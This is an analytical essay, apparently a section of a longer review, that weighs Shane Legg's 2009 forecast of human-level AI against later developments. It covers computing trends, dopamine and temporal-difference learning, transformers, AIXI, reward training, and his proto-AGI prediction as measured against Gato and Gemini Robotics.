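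Legg drew his graph in LINPACK scores, and by that measure his prediction of 10^20 FLOPS before 2030 will almost certainly fail. But his argument depended on the computing available for AI, and by that measure the prediction came true more than five years early. He hadn't foreseen that lower-precision arithmetic would account for the difference, though he was already mixing precisions in 2009, when he gave supercomputer speeds in high precision and the speed of a two-card PC in single precision.

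### Desktops and graphics cards

In the Birkbeck talk two months before the post, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s petaflop desktop computers would be widely available and supercomputers would reach an exaflop. Wood called the desktop assumption "a fairly modest extrapolation" and not particularly contentious. The supercomputer Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022, but petaflop desktops did not become widely available in time.

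A petaflop was 100 times the speed of the two-card PC in Legg's post. Nvidia's top gaming card of late 2022, the RTX 4090, performs about 83 trillion single-precision operations a second on paper, so a PC with two of them reached about a sixth of a petaflop. A petaflop in high precision was even harder to reach. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, gives the speed of the processor inside LineShine as 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts. A desktop would need 17 of them to reach a petaflop, and they would draw more than 11 kilowatts. Two gaming cards passed a petaflop on paper in 2022 only in 8-bit arithmetic, and few people owned such a machine. The assumption fails on the measures of its time, and even in low precision "widely available" is an overstatement.

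*The Teenies* makes a vaguer prediction that computers would become about 50 times faster over the 2010s. Legg said he was nervous about it because he expected serious trouble with silicon chips later in the decade. He didn't specify which computers he meant, and whether he was right depends on that. The LINPACK record rose about 85-fold between the lists of November 2009 and November 2019, more than he predicted. A PC with two of the best gaming cards of 2020 was only about seven times faster in single precision than the one he described in 2009. Unlike desktop owners, supercomputer builders could make up for slower progress in chips by buying more of them.

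Legg's worst hardware prediction was about graphics chips, which made the rest of his hardware forecast possible. He wrote in the same post that the graphics-card market would collapse during the 2010s, because the cards would become more powerful than consumers wanted and new processors might absorb their functions. Readers objected at once. One of them, Roko, offered to bet that high-end gaming PCs would still contain separate graphics chips in 2020, with the best costing at least $200. Legg said the bet missed his point, since the market could collapse while a few enthusiasts kept buying. He compared graphics with sound, saying that most people can hear the difference between a compressed music file and the original but few care enough to pay for it.

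On 15 January 2010 he softened the prediction. He reasoned that three-dimensional displays might double the demand for computing, higher resolution might multiply it by five, and better graphics by ten or a little more. Together, this roughly hundredfold increase might be enough to sustain the market until the end of the decade. If a collapse came, he now thought a company like Intel would more likely cause it, by building advanced graphics into its main processors.

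The market for graphics chips grew instead. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020 cost about $1,500, and in November of that year its chips were in 140 of the 149 TOP500 systems that used accelerators. By June 2026, Nvidia counted 238 systems with its graphics chips, nearly half the list. In his revised estimate, Legg still considered only demand from people looking at screens, but the new demand came from AI. He had evidence for this in his own year-end post, where he reported the hundredfold speed-up in training neural networks. He used that result to argue that AI researchers would benefit from graphics cards, but did not consider that they might become the main customers.

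The mistake also conflicted with Legg's larger argument. One commenter under *The Teenies* observed that video-game players were paying for progress in chips on a scale that even the US Department of Defense could not match. If the collapse had come, AI researchers would have lost the cheap hardware Legg was relying on.

### Enough hardware, or more hardware?

In his conclusion, Legg treated computing power mainly as a threshold. Once computers are fast enough, human-level AI depends on finding the right algorithms. He added that growth in computing power would remain "an important factor" because it helps researchers search for algorithms and allows those algorithms to be less efficient. But he did not suggest in the post that researchers could give an existing algorithm new abilities by training it with a thousand times more computation.

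Epoch AI writes that AI progress "is dominated by scale", and that training with more computation, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The LINPACK record took six years to grow fivefold. Someone who followed Legg's graph into the 2020s would have concluded that hardware was stagnating, even though this was the fastest build-up of computing for AI in history.

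FLOPS measure operations per second, while the size of a training run is its total number of operations. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At a steady 10^18 operations a second, the speed Legg expected by 2020, it would have lasted nearly sixteen years. At 10^20, the speed he expected by the end of the 2020s, it would have lasted 58 days. The machine he expected by 2020 would therefore have been too slow for the method that later worked, but the later machine would have been about fast enough.

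The crude count of the brain's operations suggests why the threshold could have looked lower. At a little under 10^17 operations a second, a brain performs roughly 5 × 10^25 in its first twenty years, about a tenth of the Grok 4 total. A machine running at 10^18 FLOPS could therefore have kept pace with a child's learning. But AI companies want results in months, and their present methods need far more examples than a child does. The count could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but it shows that the computing power needed to run a mind differs from the amount needed to train one quickly.

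A graph of computer speeds also leaves out the growing length of training runs. The time developers spend training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

The larger omission is the growth in spending. Training computation has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of about 1.4. Better chips alone would have produced much slower growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, though most of the world's AI computing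 probably goes to uses other than frontier models. Companies would not spend this much if they had found that computing power was no longer the issue.

In 2023, Legg described to Patel a feedback between algorithms and investment that fits this better than his 2009 post does. If he did reason this way around 2001, he left the most accurate part of his hardware argument out of the 2009 post, which made the forecast famous.

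However, the record does not show that more computing power was sufficient. Epoch combines many tests into one index of ability, and the best models gained about 6 points a year on it before September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best models have since gained 14 points a year. Epoch fits a single growth rate to training computation over the whole period, so a new method seems to have caused the faster gains. Reasoning models also use much more computation for each answer, which complicates the comparison. Still, it supports Legg's view that the algorithms were a separate problem, and that someone had to invent a method that could make good use of ten thousand times more computation.

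A trend that depends on spending and longer runs can also end sooner than one that depends on chips. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to maintain the same rate of growth. Epoch AI also expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return, around the beginning of 2028, to the earlier trend, in which the record size doubled every seven months.

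## The argument from how the brain learns

Even with enough computing power, researchers had to find the right algorithms. Legg thought the brain could help, because it has general intelligence and neuroscientists were starting to understand how it learns. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had come across far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before. He estimated that even a brief outline of the findings an AGI designer should know would fill a 20-page journal paper.

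Legg saw the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It has layers for perception and action. The lower layers handle simple, brief things, such as the edge of a cup or the bend of a finger, and the higher layers handle longer-lasting ones, such as the cup itself or making tea. A separate mechanism handles movements that need precise timing, and a system that learns from reward underlies all of this.

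Legg divided the design into two problems and estimated that each would take about ten years to solve. He expected neuroscientists to work out the reward system in that time. He thought machine-learning researchers would build something that could do the job of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that contains most of the layered processing, though he did not expect neuroscientists to work out the cortex itself. After that, according to Wood's report of the Birkbeck talk two months earlier, Legg expected many research groups to be working on brain-like AGI designs by the early 2020s, and he expected the groups with promising results to get access to the largest supercomputers.

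### Learning from the next prediction

Learning from reward is hard because the reward often comes late. A chess player who wins after forty moves has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, deals with this by correcting each prediction of future reward by the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives the rule, which in simplified notation is:

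error = reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V is the learner's prediction of the reward still to come. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the learner moves V(now) part of the way towards the better estimate, and the learning rate sets how far.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, hears a tone a second later, and gets juice a second after that. The juice is worth 1, the learning rate is one half, there is no discounting, and both predictions start at zero.

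| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice arrives | V(light) afterwards | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

On the first trial the monkey learns only about the tone. On the second, the tone already has some value, so the monkey learns something about the light when the tone arrives. By the tenth trial the monkey expects the tone and the juice, but the light is still a surprise because nothing predicts it. The error has therefore moved from the reward to the earliest sign of it. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error is about −1 at the moment the juice was due.

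Neuroscientists found almost exactly this pattern in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the main study, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan (later Legg's supervisor) and Read Montague published in 1997. In monkeys, 55% to 80% of the recorded midbrain neurons that release dopamine fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for a reward appeared. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward did not come. The three scientists proposed that dopamine broadcasts the temporal-difference error to the rest of the brain, which uses it to learn.

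This was only a correlation, but by 2009 researchers were getting better tools. Legg noted on a slide at Birkbeck that new genetically modified mice let them switch parts of the reward system on and off. Researchers later used the same kind of control in rats to test blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, adding a tone to the light teaches it almost nothing about the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. When the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the tone, as they should if dopamine carries the error.

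### Habits and plans

Temporal-difference learning is usually model-free, meaning the learner stores how good a situation or action has turned out to be, but not why. A rat that has often found cheese on the left side of a maze will turn left. If someone moves the cheese, the rat has to make several disappointing trips before the stored value falls. A model-based learner knows the layout of the maze and can work out a new route as soon as it learns where the cheese is.

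Jensen simulated the difference in a small grid world. After forty rounds he moved the goal and gave the model-based learner the new rewards, and it quickly changed its route. The simple temporal-difference learner could not use this information. But planning required much more computation for each decision, which is a problem for an animal that has to act fast. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, reviewed four generations of experiments on this distinction, which other researchers describe as the one between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Animals use both methods, and Legg listed the brain's ability to switch between them as one of the features an AGI designer should notice.

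He also listed other ways the brain seemed to learn. It seemed to reward itself for finding informative cues and even for developing concepts, and to keep track of uncertainty and of changes in its surroundings. The design looked sensible to him because he would have expected the same features in a sophisticated artificial learner.

### How hints shrink the search

A commenter under the post was not convinced. He had read a fair number of neuroscience papers over the previous year and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Research on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, had given him one new idea, but he could not tell when anything would become clearer.

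Legg answered with the example of reinforcement learning. The brain uses it, so it can be an important part of a design that works, though many people had told him over the years that it had nothing to do with AGI. He described the two modes of learning and the internal rewards for informative cues as further hints. He wrote that as hints accumulate, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially".

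If a design involves thirty yes-or-no choices, there are about a billion possible designs. Each hint that settles one choice removes half of them, so ten hints leave about a million. The hints have to be true, independent of each other, and about choices that matter. "Use reinforcement learning" rules out many designs in theory but leaves open what the learner should represent, which is most of the design work.

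The inference has two other weaknesses. The search space shrinks as neuroscientists find more hints, but the argument does not establish how quickly they will find them, so the commenter's complaint about the missing timeline still stands. A hint also shows only that one kind of design works, so researchers who keep to brain-like designs may overlook an easier solution elsewhere.

Legg's best example also owed less to neuroscience than he suggested. Sutton and Barto had published temporal-difference learning before anyone connected it with dopamine. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the algorithm extended the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner model, which psychologists based on the behaviour of animals in conditioning experiments. The dopamine findings gave AI researchers a reason to keep an algorithm they already had. That is useful, especially to someone whose colleagues dismiss the algorithm, but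 it did not give them a new one.

### A substitute for the cortex

Legg expected neuroscientists studying the cortex to be of little use to AGI projects for at least five years. He thought researchers would soon have much more detailed wiring diagrams, but that the wiring alone would not be very enlightening. Under *The Teenies* he added that such a diagram would not show how strong the connections were. He thought watching the cortex at work would be more useful, but the methods were limited, and someone would still have to make sense of even good recordings.

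He therefore looked to machine learning for what he called "hierarchical temporal generative models". A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce or predict similar data. "Temporal" means that it handles sequences, and "hierarchical" that it builds complex features out of simpler ones. He named four lines of research that might lead there and ended the list with "etc.":

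- A deep belief network is a stack of simple networks, each of which learns to model the activity of the one below. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues had shown in 2006 how to train such a stack one layer at a time.
- A temporal graphical model represents a changing situation as a web of probabilities, with links to show which quantities directly affect which others. It can estimate something hidden, such as the word a speaker intended, from a series of noisy observations.
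- A liquid computation model feeds its input into a fixed network with random connections, where it sets off ripples of activity. Training adjusts only a simple final stage that reads the ripples.
- Slow feature analysis looks for quantities that change slowly while the raw input changes fast. When a person walks past a camera, every pixel flickers but the person's identity stays the same, so the slow quantity is usually the interesting one.

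Legg was especially fond of echo state networks, which are closely related to the liquid models. He liked that something so simple could compute many things at once in a "mixed up convoluted way", and he suspected that some processing in the brain was similar. He planned to spend most of 2010 on the cortex problem.

### The disagreement with Tenenbaum

Carl Shulman objected to Legg's confidence, arguing that if most people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would not put 90% on the years from 2018 to 2036, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power together. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he acknowledged they were probably a biased sample. The bias could be large, since people who already expect AGI soon have the most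 reason to study all three.

Shulman then cited someone outside that circle, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who builds mathematical models of how people learn from a few examples. Tenenbaum disagreed "very strongly" with Legg's estimates, especially the 90% one. Shulman did not give Tenenbaum's own dates or reasons, so the exchange shows only that a well-qualified expert thought Legg was far too confident.

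"Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He probably meant it, since he had warned the Birkbeck audience that nobody would have a practical theory of safe AI by the early 2020s. But he set Tenenbaum's view aside because he thought cognitive science was unlikely to help AGI research much. When Shulman asked why, Legg admitted he had not had much exposure to the field. The papers people had sent him seemed shaky and speculative, almost like philosophy, and he thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

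This was a weak reply, because Tenenbaum could have been right that a 90% range of nineteen years was too narrow even if his approach to building AI was unproductive. Legg's opinion of cognitive science has not held up very well either. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in simple sentences, and published the result in the journal *Cognitive Science*. Elman's network is a closer ancestor of today's language models than anything in Legg's account of the brain.

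A post on the Foresight Institute's blog, *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, quoted the passage on reward learning, and its author tended to agree with Legg's analysis and predictions.

### Did neuroscientists work out reward learning?

Legg had asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years. They said they would, and that they already had a pretty good idea of how it works. For most of the following decade, their confidence looked justified. In 2020, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the dopamine theory was one of the most successful quantitative theories in neuroscience and had been tested in thousands of experiments.

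They also extended standard temporal-difference learning, which predicts the average reward. If an animal gets 1 drop of water half the time and 9 drops the other half, it learns to expect 5. Suppose one predictor responds three times as strongly to rewards above its prediction as to rewards below it. It settles at 7, where the upward and downward adjustments balance, and a predictor with the opposite bias settles at 3. A population of predictors with different biases can represent the whole range of possible rewards.

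AI researchers had already found that this method, distributional reinforcement learning, improved scores on Atari video games. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, of Legg's company DeepMind, worked with a Harvard laboratory to look for it in mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each dopamine neuron, they found the amount of water that left its firing rate unchanged, which corresponds to its predicted reward. These predictions differed between neurons by more than chance would explain, and were higher in neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises. The researchers could reconstruct the spread of rewards from the firing rates alone. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, by another group, later reported similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex.

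The result is good evidence for a link between the brain and reinforcement learning, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote that it gave them more confidence that AI research was on the right track. It is the kind of hint Legg described, but once again AI researchers had the algorithm first, and engineers had already adopted it.

More recent experiments have challenged the theory itself. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water. Trials were one minute apart for the first group and ten minutes apart for the second, so in an hour of training a day the first group got 50 pairings and the second got 6. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only 8.8, so both learned in about the same total time. A temporal-difference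 model can match this result if someone sets its learning rate ten times higher for the second group, but the standard theory doesn't predict that the rate should change.

Burke and colleagues prefer a theory called ANCCR, in which learning runs backwards. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that, in this model, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for whatever came before it. The memory of a cue fades more slowly when rewards are further apart, so the animal learns more from each one. On this view, dopamine signals that one event seems to cause another, rather than that a prediction was wrong. Qian and colleagues tested the two theories by giving mice extra rewards, some with a cue of their own and some without. The uncued rewards weakened the mice's earlier learning more, which Qian's group took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory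 erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this reading, on the grounds that the mice may have treated the different cues as one.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence for the older theory. The team used seven patterns of light pulses to stimulate one type of neuron in a mouse's nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. The dopamine neurons responded roughly to the change in the signal rather than its level, with a burst when it rose and a dip when it fell. A temporal-difference calculation also measures change, by subtracting one prediction from the next. The team estimated the circuit's discount factor at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away worth about half as much as an immediate one.

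Both sets of findings can be correct if dopamine neurons do several jobs. Dudhabhate and Costa emphasise that many of these neurons do not signal reward errors, and that dopamine helps animals learn even where there is no reward. They think the field is probably moving to a new theory that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or replace it.

The experts' ten-year forecast was therefore too confident. By 2020 neuroscientists knew far more about reward learning than in 2009, but they had not settled how it works and still haven't. Legg's shorter forecast failed more clearly. He wrote that there was evidence for three versions of temporal-difference learning in the brain and that the picture should clear up "in the next year or so". In one version, actor-critic, one component chooses actions and another predicts reward and supplies the error. The other two, Q-learning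 and Sarsa, learn a value for each action. Jensen illustrates the difference between them with a learner that walks beside a cliff and sometimes steps at random. Q-learning values each action as if every later step will be the best one, so it learns the short path along the edge. Sarsa takes the random steps into account, so it learns a path farther from the edge. Fourteen years after Legg's post, Jensen could still cite dopamine studies in favour of each.

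Whether monkeys' brains use Q-learning hardly mattered for the arrival of AGI, because engineers can use it either way. In 2013, DeepMind researchers combined it with a deep neural network that learned to play Atari games.

### What took the cortex's place

The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the best candidate for Legg's substitute. A language model built on it receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer of the model updates every token's representation with information from the earlier tokens that seem relevant to it. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the strengths of all the connections to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning because they help it predict.

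This is a generative model of sequences with many layers, so it fits Legg's description quite well. The word "hierarchical" fits least well, if Legg meant it as he did in his account of the brain. A standard transformer works on the same tokens at every layer and has no layer set aside for slower or longer events, though it can learn to represent them.

Legg guessed that the substitute would exist "sometime in the next 10 years", meaning by the end of 2019. The transformer existed by then, but it is harder to say when transformers became "sufficiently powerful", as he required. GPT-3, a language model that could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, came out in mid-2020. Allowing for a year's error, the prediction was impressive, since few people at the time expected neural networks to become nearly that capable.

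It is debatable whether a language model fills the role of the cortex, but Legg seems to think it roughly does. In 2023 he told Patel that a model's weights, the connection strengths it learns in training, were like the synapses in the cortex, and that the text it is currently processing was like working memory, though he thought a third kind of memory was missing. He also said that developers now knew how to build models with some degree of understanding, which "did not exist in the past". A transformer needs far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, so it does not learn the way the cortex does. But Legg had asked only for something to play the cortex's part within an AGI, which does not require learning the same way.

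None of his four named candidates became the solution. Deep belief networks came closest because they helped revive interest in many-layered networks, but by about 2012 researchers had found that they could train deep networks directly on large amounts of data, and they mostly stopped using the layer-by-layer method. The liquid and echo state models leave most of their connections random, whereas a transformer learns nearly all of them. Legg had the right general area and an open-ended list, which is about as much as anyone could expect from a guess made eight years before the transformer was invented.

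### Reward on top of prediction

Legg's design also needed a reward system, and developers have added one. From 2022, they trained chatbots using human ratings of the chatbots' answers. The larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released reasoning models that had learned to work through problems at length through reinforcement learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for reward training in January 2025. Its model wrote several answers to the same mathematics problem, and a program checked which were correct. If 4 out of 16 are correct, the average score is 0.25, so a correct answer scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. With this method and no worked examples of reasoning to imitate, the model's score on a hard American mathematics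 competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Reward training has since become a standard stage in building leading models, and by 2026 developers were also using it on long tasks such as programming.

DeepSeek's method leaves out temporal-difference learning, the part of the brain's design that Legg thought neuroscientists understood best. In temporal-difference learning, a system predicts its future reward at each step and corrects the prediction at the next. DeepSeek's method instead scores the finished answer and applies that score to the whole answer. It descends from an algorithm that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. (The usual method for training on human ratings did include a component that predicts reward, so temporal-difference ideas are not absent from language models.) Reinforcement learning did turn out to matter for AGI, as Legg told the doubtful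 commenter, but using it did not require knowing how dopamine works.

### AIXI and the sequence predictor

By 2023 Legg had a different explanation for why language models were so promising. It drew on his doctoral work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's combination of Solomonoff's predictor with a search for the most rewarding actions. The predictor gives each program that fits the observations so far a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program two bits longer counts a quarter as much. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits with 80% of the weight and one of 12 bits with 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 behind the left door and nothing behind the right, while the longer one predicts nothing on the left and 3 on the right. The left door is worth 0.8 on average and the right door 0.6, so AIXI chooses the left. After each new observation, it discards the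 programs that predicted wrongly and repeats the calculation. The full calculation can't be carried out because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will finish running.

Rough approximations can run, however. At Birkbeck, Legg described a program called MC-AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without built-in knowledge of how to play well. Its developers were starting to teach it draughts.

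Legg told Patel that AIXI shows how much of the problem lies in prediction. He said you can turn an extremely good sequence predictor into a general agent by adding search and a reward signal, which he called "just sort of another step". He thought the large models of 2023 were such predictors but lacked search, and that developers would extend them into powerful agents. He did not expect models to go truly beyond their training data without something like the search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo found its most famous move by picking out an option that human players would probably not choose and exploring where it led.

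The reasoning models released eleven months later fit this account fairly well. They start with a strong predictor, get a reward signal, and try several lines of thought before they answer. They still match AIXI only loosely. AIXI is purely model-based, and reward affects its predictions only as one more thing to predict. DeepSeek's kind of training is closer to model-free learning because it strengthens whatever has worked before, though that includes a habit of planning in words. A language model also learns first from human writing, while AIXI learns only from the results of its own actions.

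Legg's reading is not simply hindsight. Patel pointed out that Legg's 2008 thesis had suggested filling in missing words in a text as a test of intelligence, which is close to how developers train language models. The 2009 design also has the same basic structure as AIXI, if the cortex is the predictor and the reward system supplies the goal. But the post presents that design as a lesson from neuroscience and never mentions AIXI, which Legg had explained to the Birkbeck audience two months before.

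### The reasons and the date

Legg was right to separate learning a model of the world from learning through rewards. Machine learning produced such a model while the cortex was still poorly understood, and developers then trained it with rewards. Few forecasts from 2009 describe the AI of the 2020s as well as his.

He was much less right about where the progress would come from. If neuroscientists had learned nothing new about reward or the cortex after 2009, Google's researchers could still have designed the transformer, and OpenAI and DeepSeek could still have rewarded their models for correct answers. But none of them would have got far without the growth in computing power and the huge supply of text on the internet. The brain did have some influence, since artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and DeepMind's Atari player relearned from stored experiences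 much as the hippocampus replays memories. But these ideas were either much older than the forecast or not essential to language models.

The 2009 post does not mention machines learning from text. Legg was thinking of a system that perceives and acts, as an animal does, and has to discover the world for itself. A language model can start from what people have already discovered and written down, a shortcut he could not have found by studying animal brains. One sentence in *The Teenies*, which he wrote at about the same time, explains what happened better than the long passage on the brain does. In it, he listed growing quantities of data, along with computing power and better algorithms, among the reasons why machine learning would become more important.

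In Legg's defence, his forecast did not depend on any particular candidate, and his list of them ended with "etc." If several approaches each have a modest chance of success, it can be quite likely that at least one will work, and a forecaster can rationally expect this without knowing which. This is a reason to expect that something would work eventually, but to give a date, Legg also needed a reason to think it would take ten years and not thirty. He called his estimate for the cortex a guess.

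The history of the forecast gives further reason to doubt that the date came from the brain argument. By his own account, Legg had predicted 2025 since 1999, and he learned most of his neuroscience in 2009. After a year that changed how he thought AGI would work, he still considered 2025 the most likely year for it.

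## His shorter-range predictions and how they turned out

Legg also made several predictions with earlier deadlines than his AGI forecast. Most of those deadlines have passed, so these predictions are easier to judge.

### An "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019

When Legg repeated his AGI forecast on 31 December 2011, he added that he expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", which means by the end of 2019. He set these conditions:

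- One system has basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language.
- It has essentially learnt these abilities, without programmers building them in.
- It can solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

The prediction would mean little without the list, because AGI researchers used the term "proto-AGI" loosely. At their 2012 conference in Oxford, they were already presenting software under that name.

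By the end of 2019, researchers had taught each of the four abilities to separate systems, but no well-known system combined all four. Phones recognised speech, the language model GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI's robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube. The hand had learnt its finger movements, but a conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

Two projects from 2017 each combined three of the four abilities of vision, hearing, language and movement. *One Model To Learn Them All* describes MultiModel, a single network that Google researchers trained on eight tasks at once, including speech recognition, image classification, captioning and translation. It did not control movement. A DeepMind team trained an agent to walk around simulated rooms and find objects named in written instructions. The agent learnt vision, movement and language together, and could follow some combinations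 of words it had not seen before, but it had no hearing. The prediction had therefore failed when its deadline arrived.

People usually compare Legg's description with a later system, Gato, which Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* introduced on 12 May 2022. Gato is one network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It turns everything it handles into a sequence of tokens. A picture becomes a row of small patches, a sentence becomes pieces of words, and the angle of a robot's joint becomes one of 1,024 possible values. The network is a transformer that predicts the next item in the sequence, and when that item is an action, the game or the robot arm carries it out.

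DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. The model had about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Its developers kept it small so it could control a robot arm in real time. It learnt mostly by imitating specialist AI agents, and on 450 of the tasks it scored at least half as well as the expert it had copied. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games. Its conversation was poor, and in one published sample it gave the capital of France as Marseille.

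Gato did less well on Legg's last condition. It succeeded about half the time at stacking blocks whose shapes it had not trained on, but this problem was only modestly new. It usually needed more training on demonstrations to learn a wholly new task.

Readers on LessWrong accepted Gato as Legg's proto-AGI but disagreed about how accurate his prediction was. One called the prediction surprisingly close and guessed that a determined team could have built a qualifying system in 2019, though nobody was trying very hard. Another counted Gato as three years late, dating it to November 2022, when a journal published the paper. Gato was announced that May, which makes the delay a little over 28 months.

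Some evidence supports the generous reading. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing, estimated that training Gato would cost about $50,000, while a leading language model of the same year cost more than $11 million. The transformer had existed since 2017, and so had many kinds of specialist agent for a network to imitate. According to a forum post about the announcement, also called *A Generalist Agent*, the main lesson was that developers who can build hundreds of specialist agents can now merge them into one without much trouble. But Legg predicted that he would see such a system, not just that one would be possible. Lack of effort is also a poor excuse, because he co-founded the company best placed to build it.

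Neither reading accounts for Gato's inability to process sound. A developer could have added a speech recogniser to turn spoken words into text for Gato, and Legg's word "system" would allow that, but nobody had shown the combination. A better candidate appeared in March 2024, when the American company Figure demonstrated a humanoid robot that listened to a spoken request for food and handed over the apple on the table. When a man asked it why, it explained its choice while picking up rubbish. Figure said that the robot had learnt these behaviours. If a short staged demonstration counts, the prediction came true a little over four years late.

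Later robots meet the conditions more convincingly. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent that controls robots, navigates, plays video games and operates software. In simulated rooms it had not seen, it picked up an object in 83% of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how much of a task a robot model completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when it had to make new movements.

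Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026), it turns what a robot sees and hears into motor commands and controls a humanoid's whole body, though its dexterity still lags. The full system consists of three models. One of them, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), talks with people and makes plans, then hands the movement to another model. Legg asked for a system, not a single network, so splitting the work between models does not disqualify it.

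Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the next version on 10 November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology article, gives results from tests on more than 200 tasks. The new model closed the lid of a black toolbox 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, while the earlier model's success rate was 0% on both. The new model succeeded 96% of the time on a Mercedes-Benz production line, though one reader quoted in the article pointed out that the other 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

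Legg's prediction was wrong by two to four years, depending on whether hearing is considered essential. He had required only a basic level of each ability, but language advanced much faster than movement. Language models were already writing professional software by the time robots could do simple household jobs reliably.

### Predictions for the 2010s

In *The Teenies*, his January 2010 list of predictions for the decade, Legg wrote that he felt he was mostly predicting the obvious, and hoped the list was specific enough for him to check in 2020.

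Legg expected more groups to start AGI projects, "particularly from 2015 onwards", and said these groups would become more mainstream, serious and well funded. One commenter thought this sounded more like a wish, since funding depends on public feeling, which nobody can forecast. Legg replied that AGI was slowly becoming more respectable, from a low base. He also said that he and a few colleagues were looking for money for a project, and thought venture capitalists were probably the wrong people to ask first.

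The prediction was right, including the year. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in it in 2019. Legg helped to make the prediction come true, but he could not have arranged OpenAI's founding. (He was wrong about venture capitalists. One of DeepMind's first backers was Founders Fund, a venture capital firm.)

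He attributed the growth to faster computers, better learning algorithms and a better understanding of the brain's architecture. The first two mattered far more than the third.

Legg wrote that some of the new groups would produce "small AGIs" that learnt to do interesting things but were nowhere near human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, fits this fairly well. The same program taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the best existing programs at all three. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, and someone had to give it the rules, so calling it a small AGI is generous. The second half of the prediction more clearly came true, since no AI system of 2019 was close to human level across a wide range of tasks.

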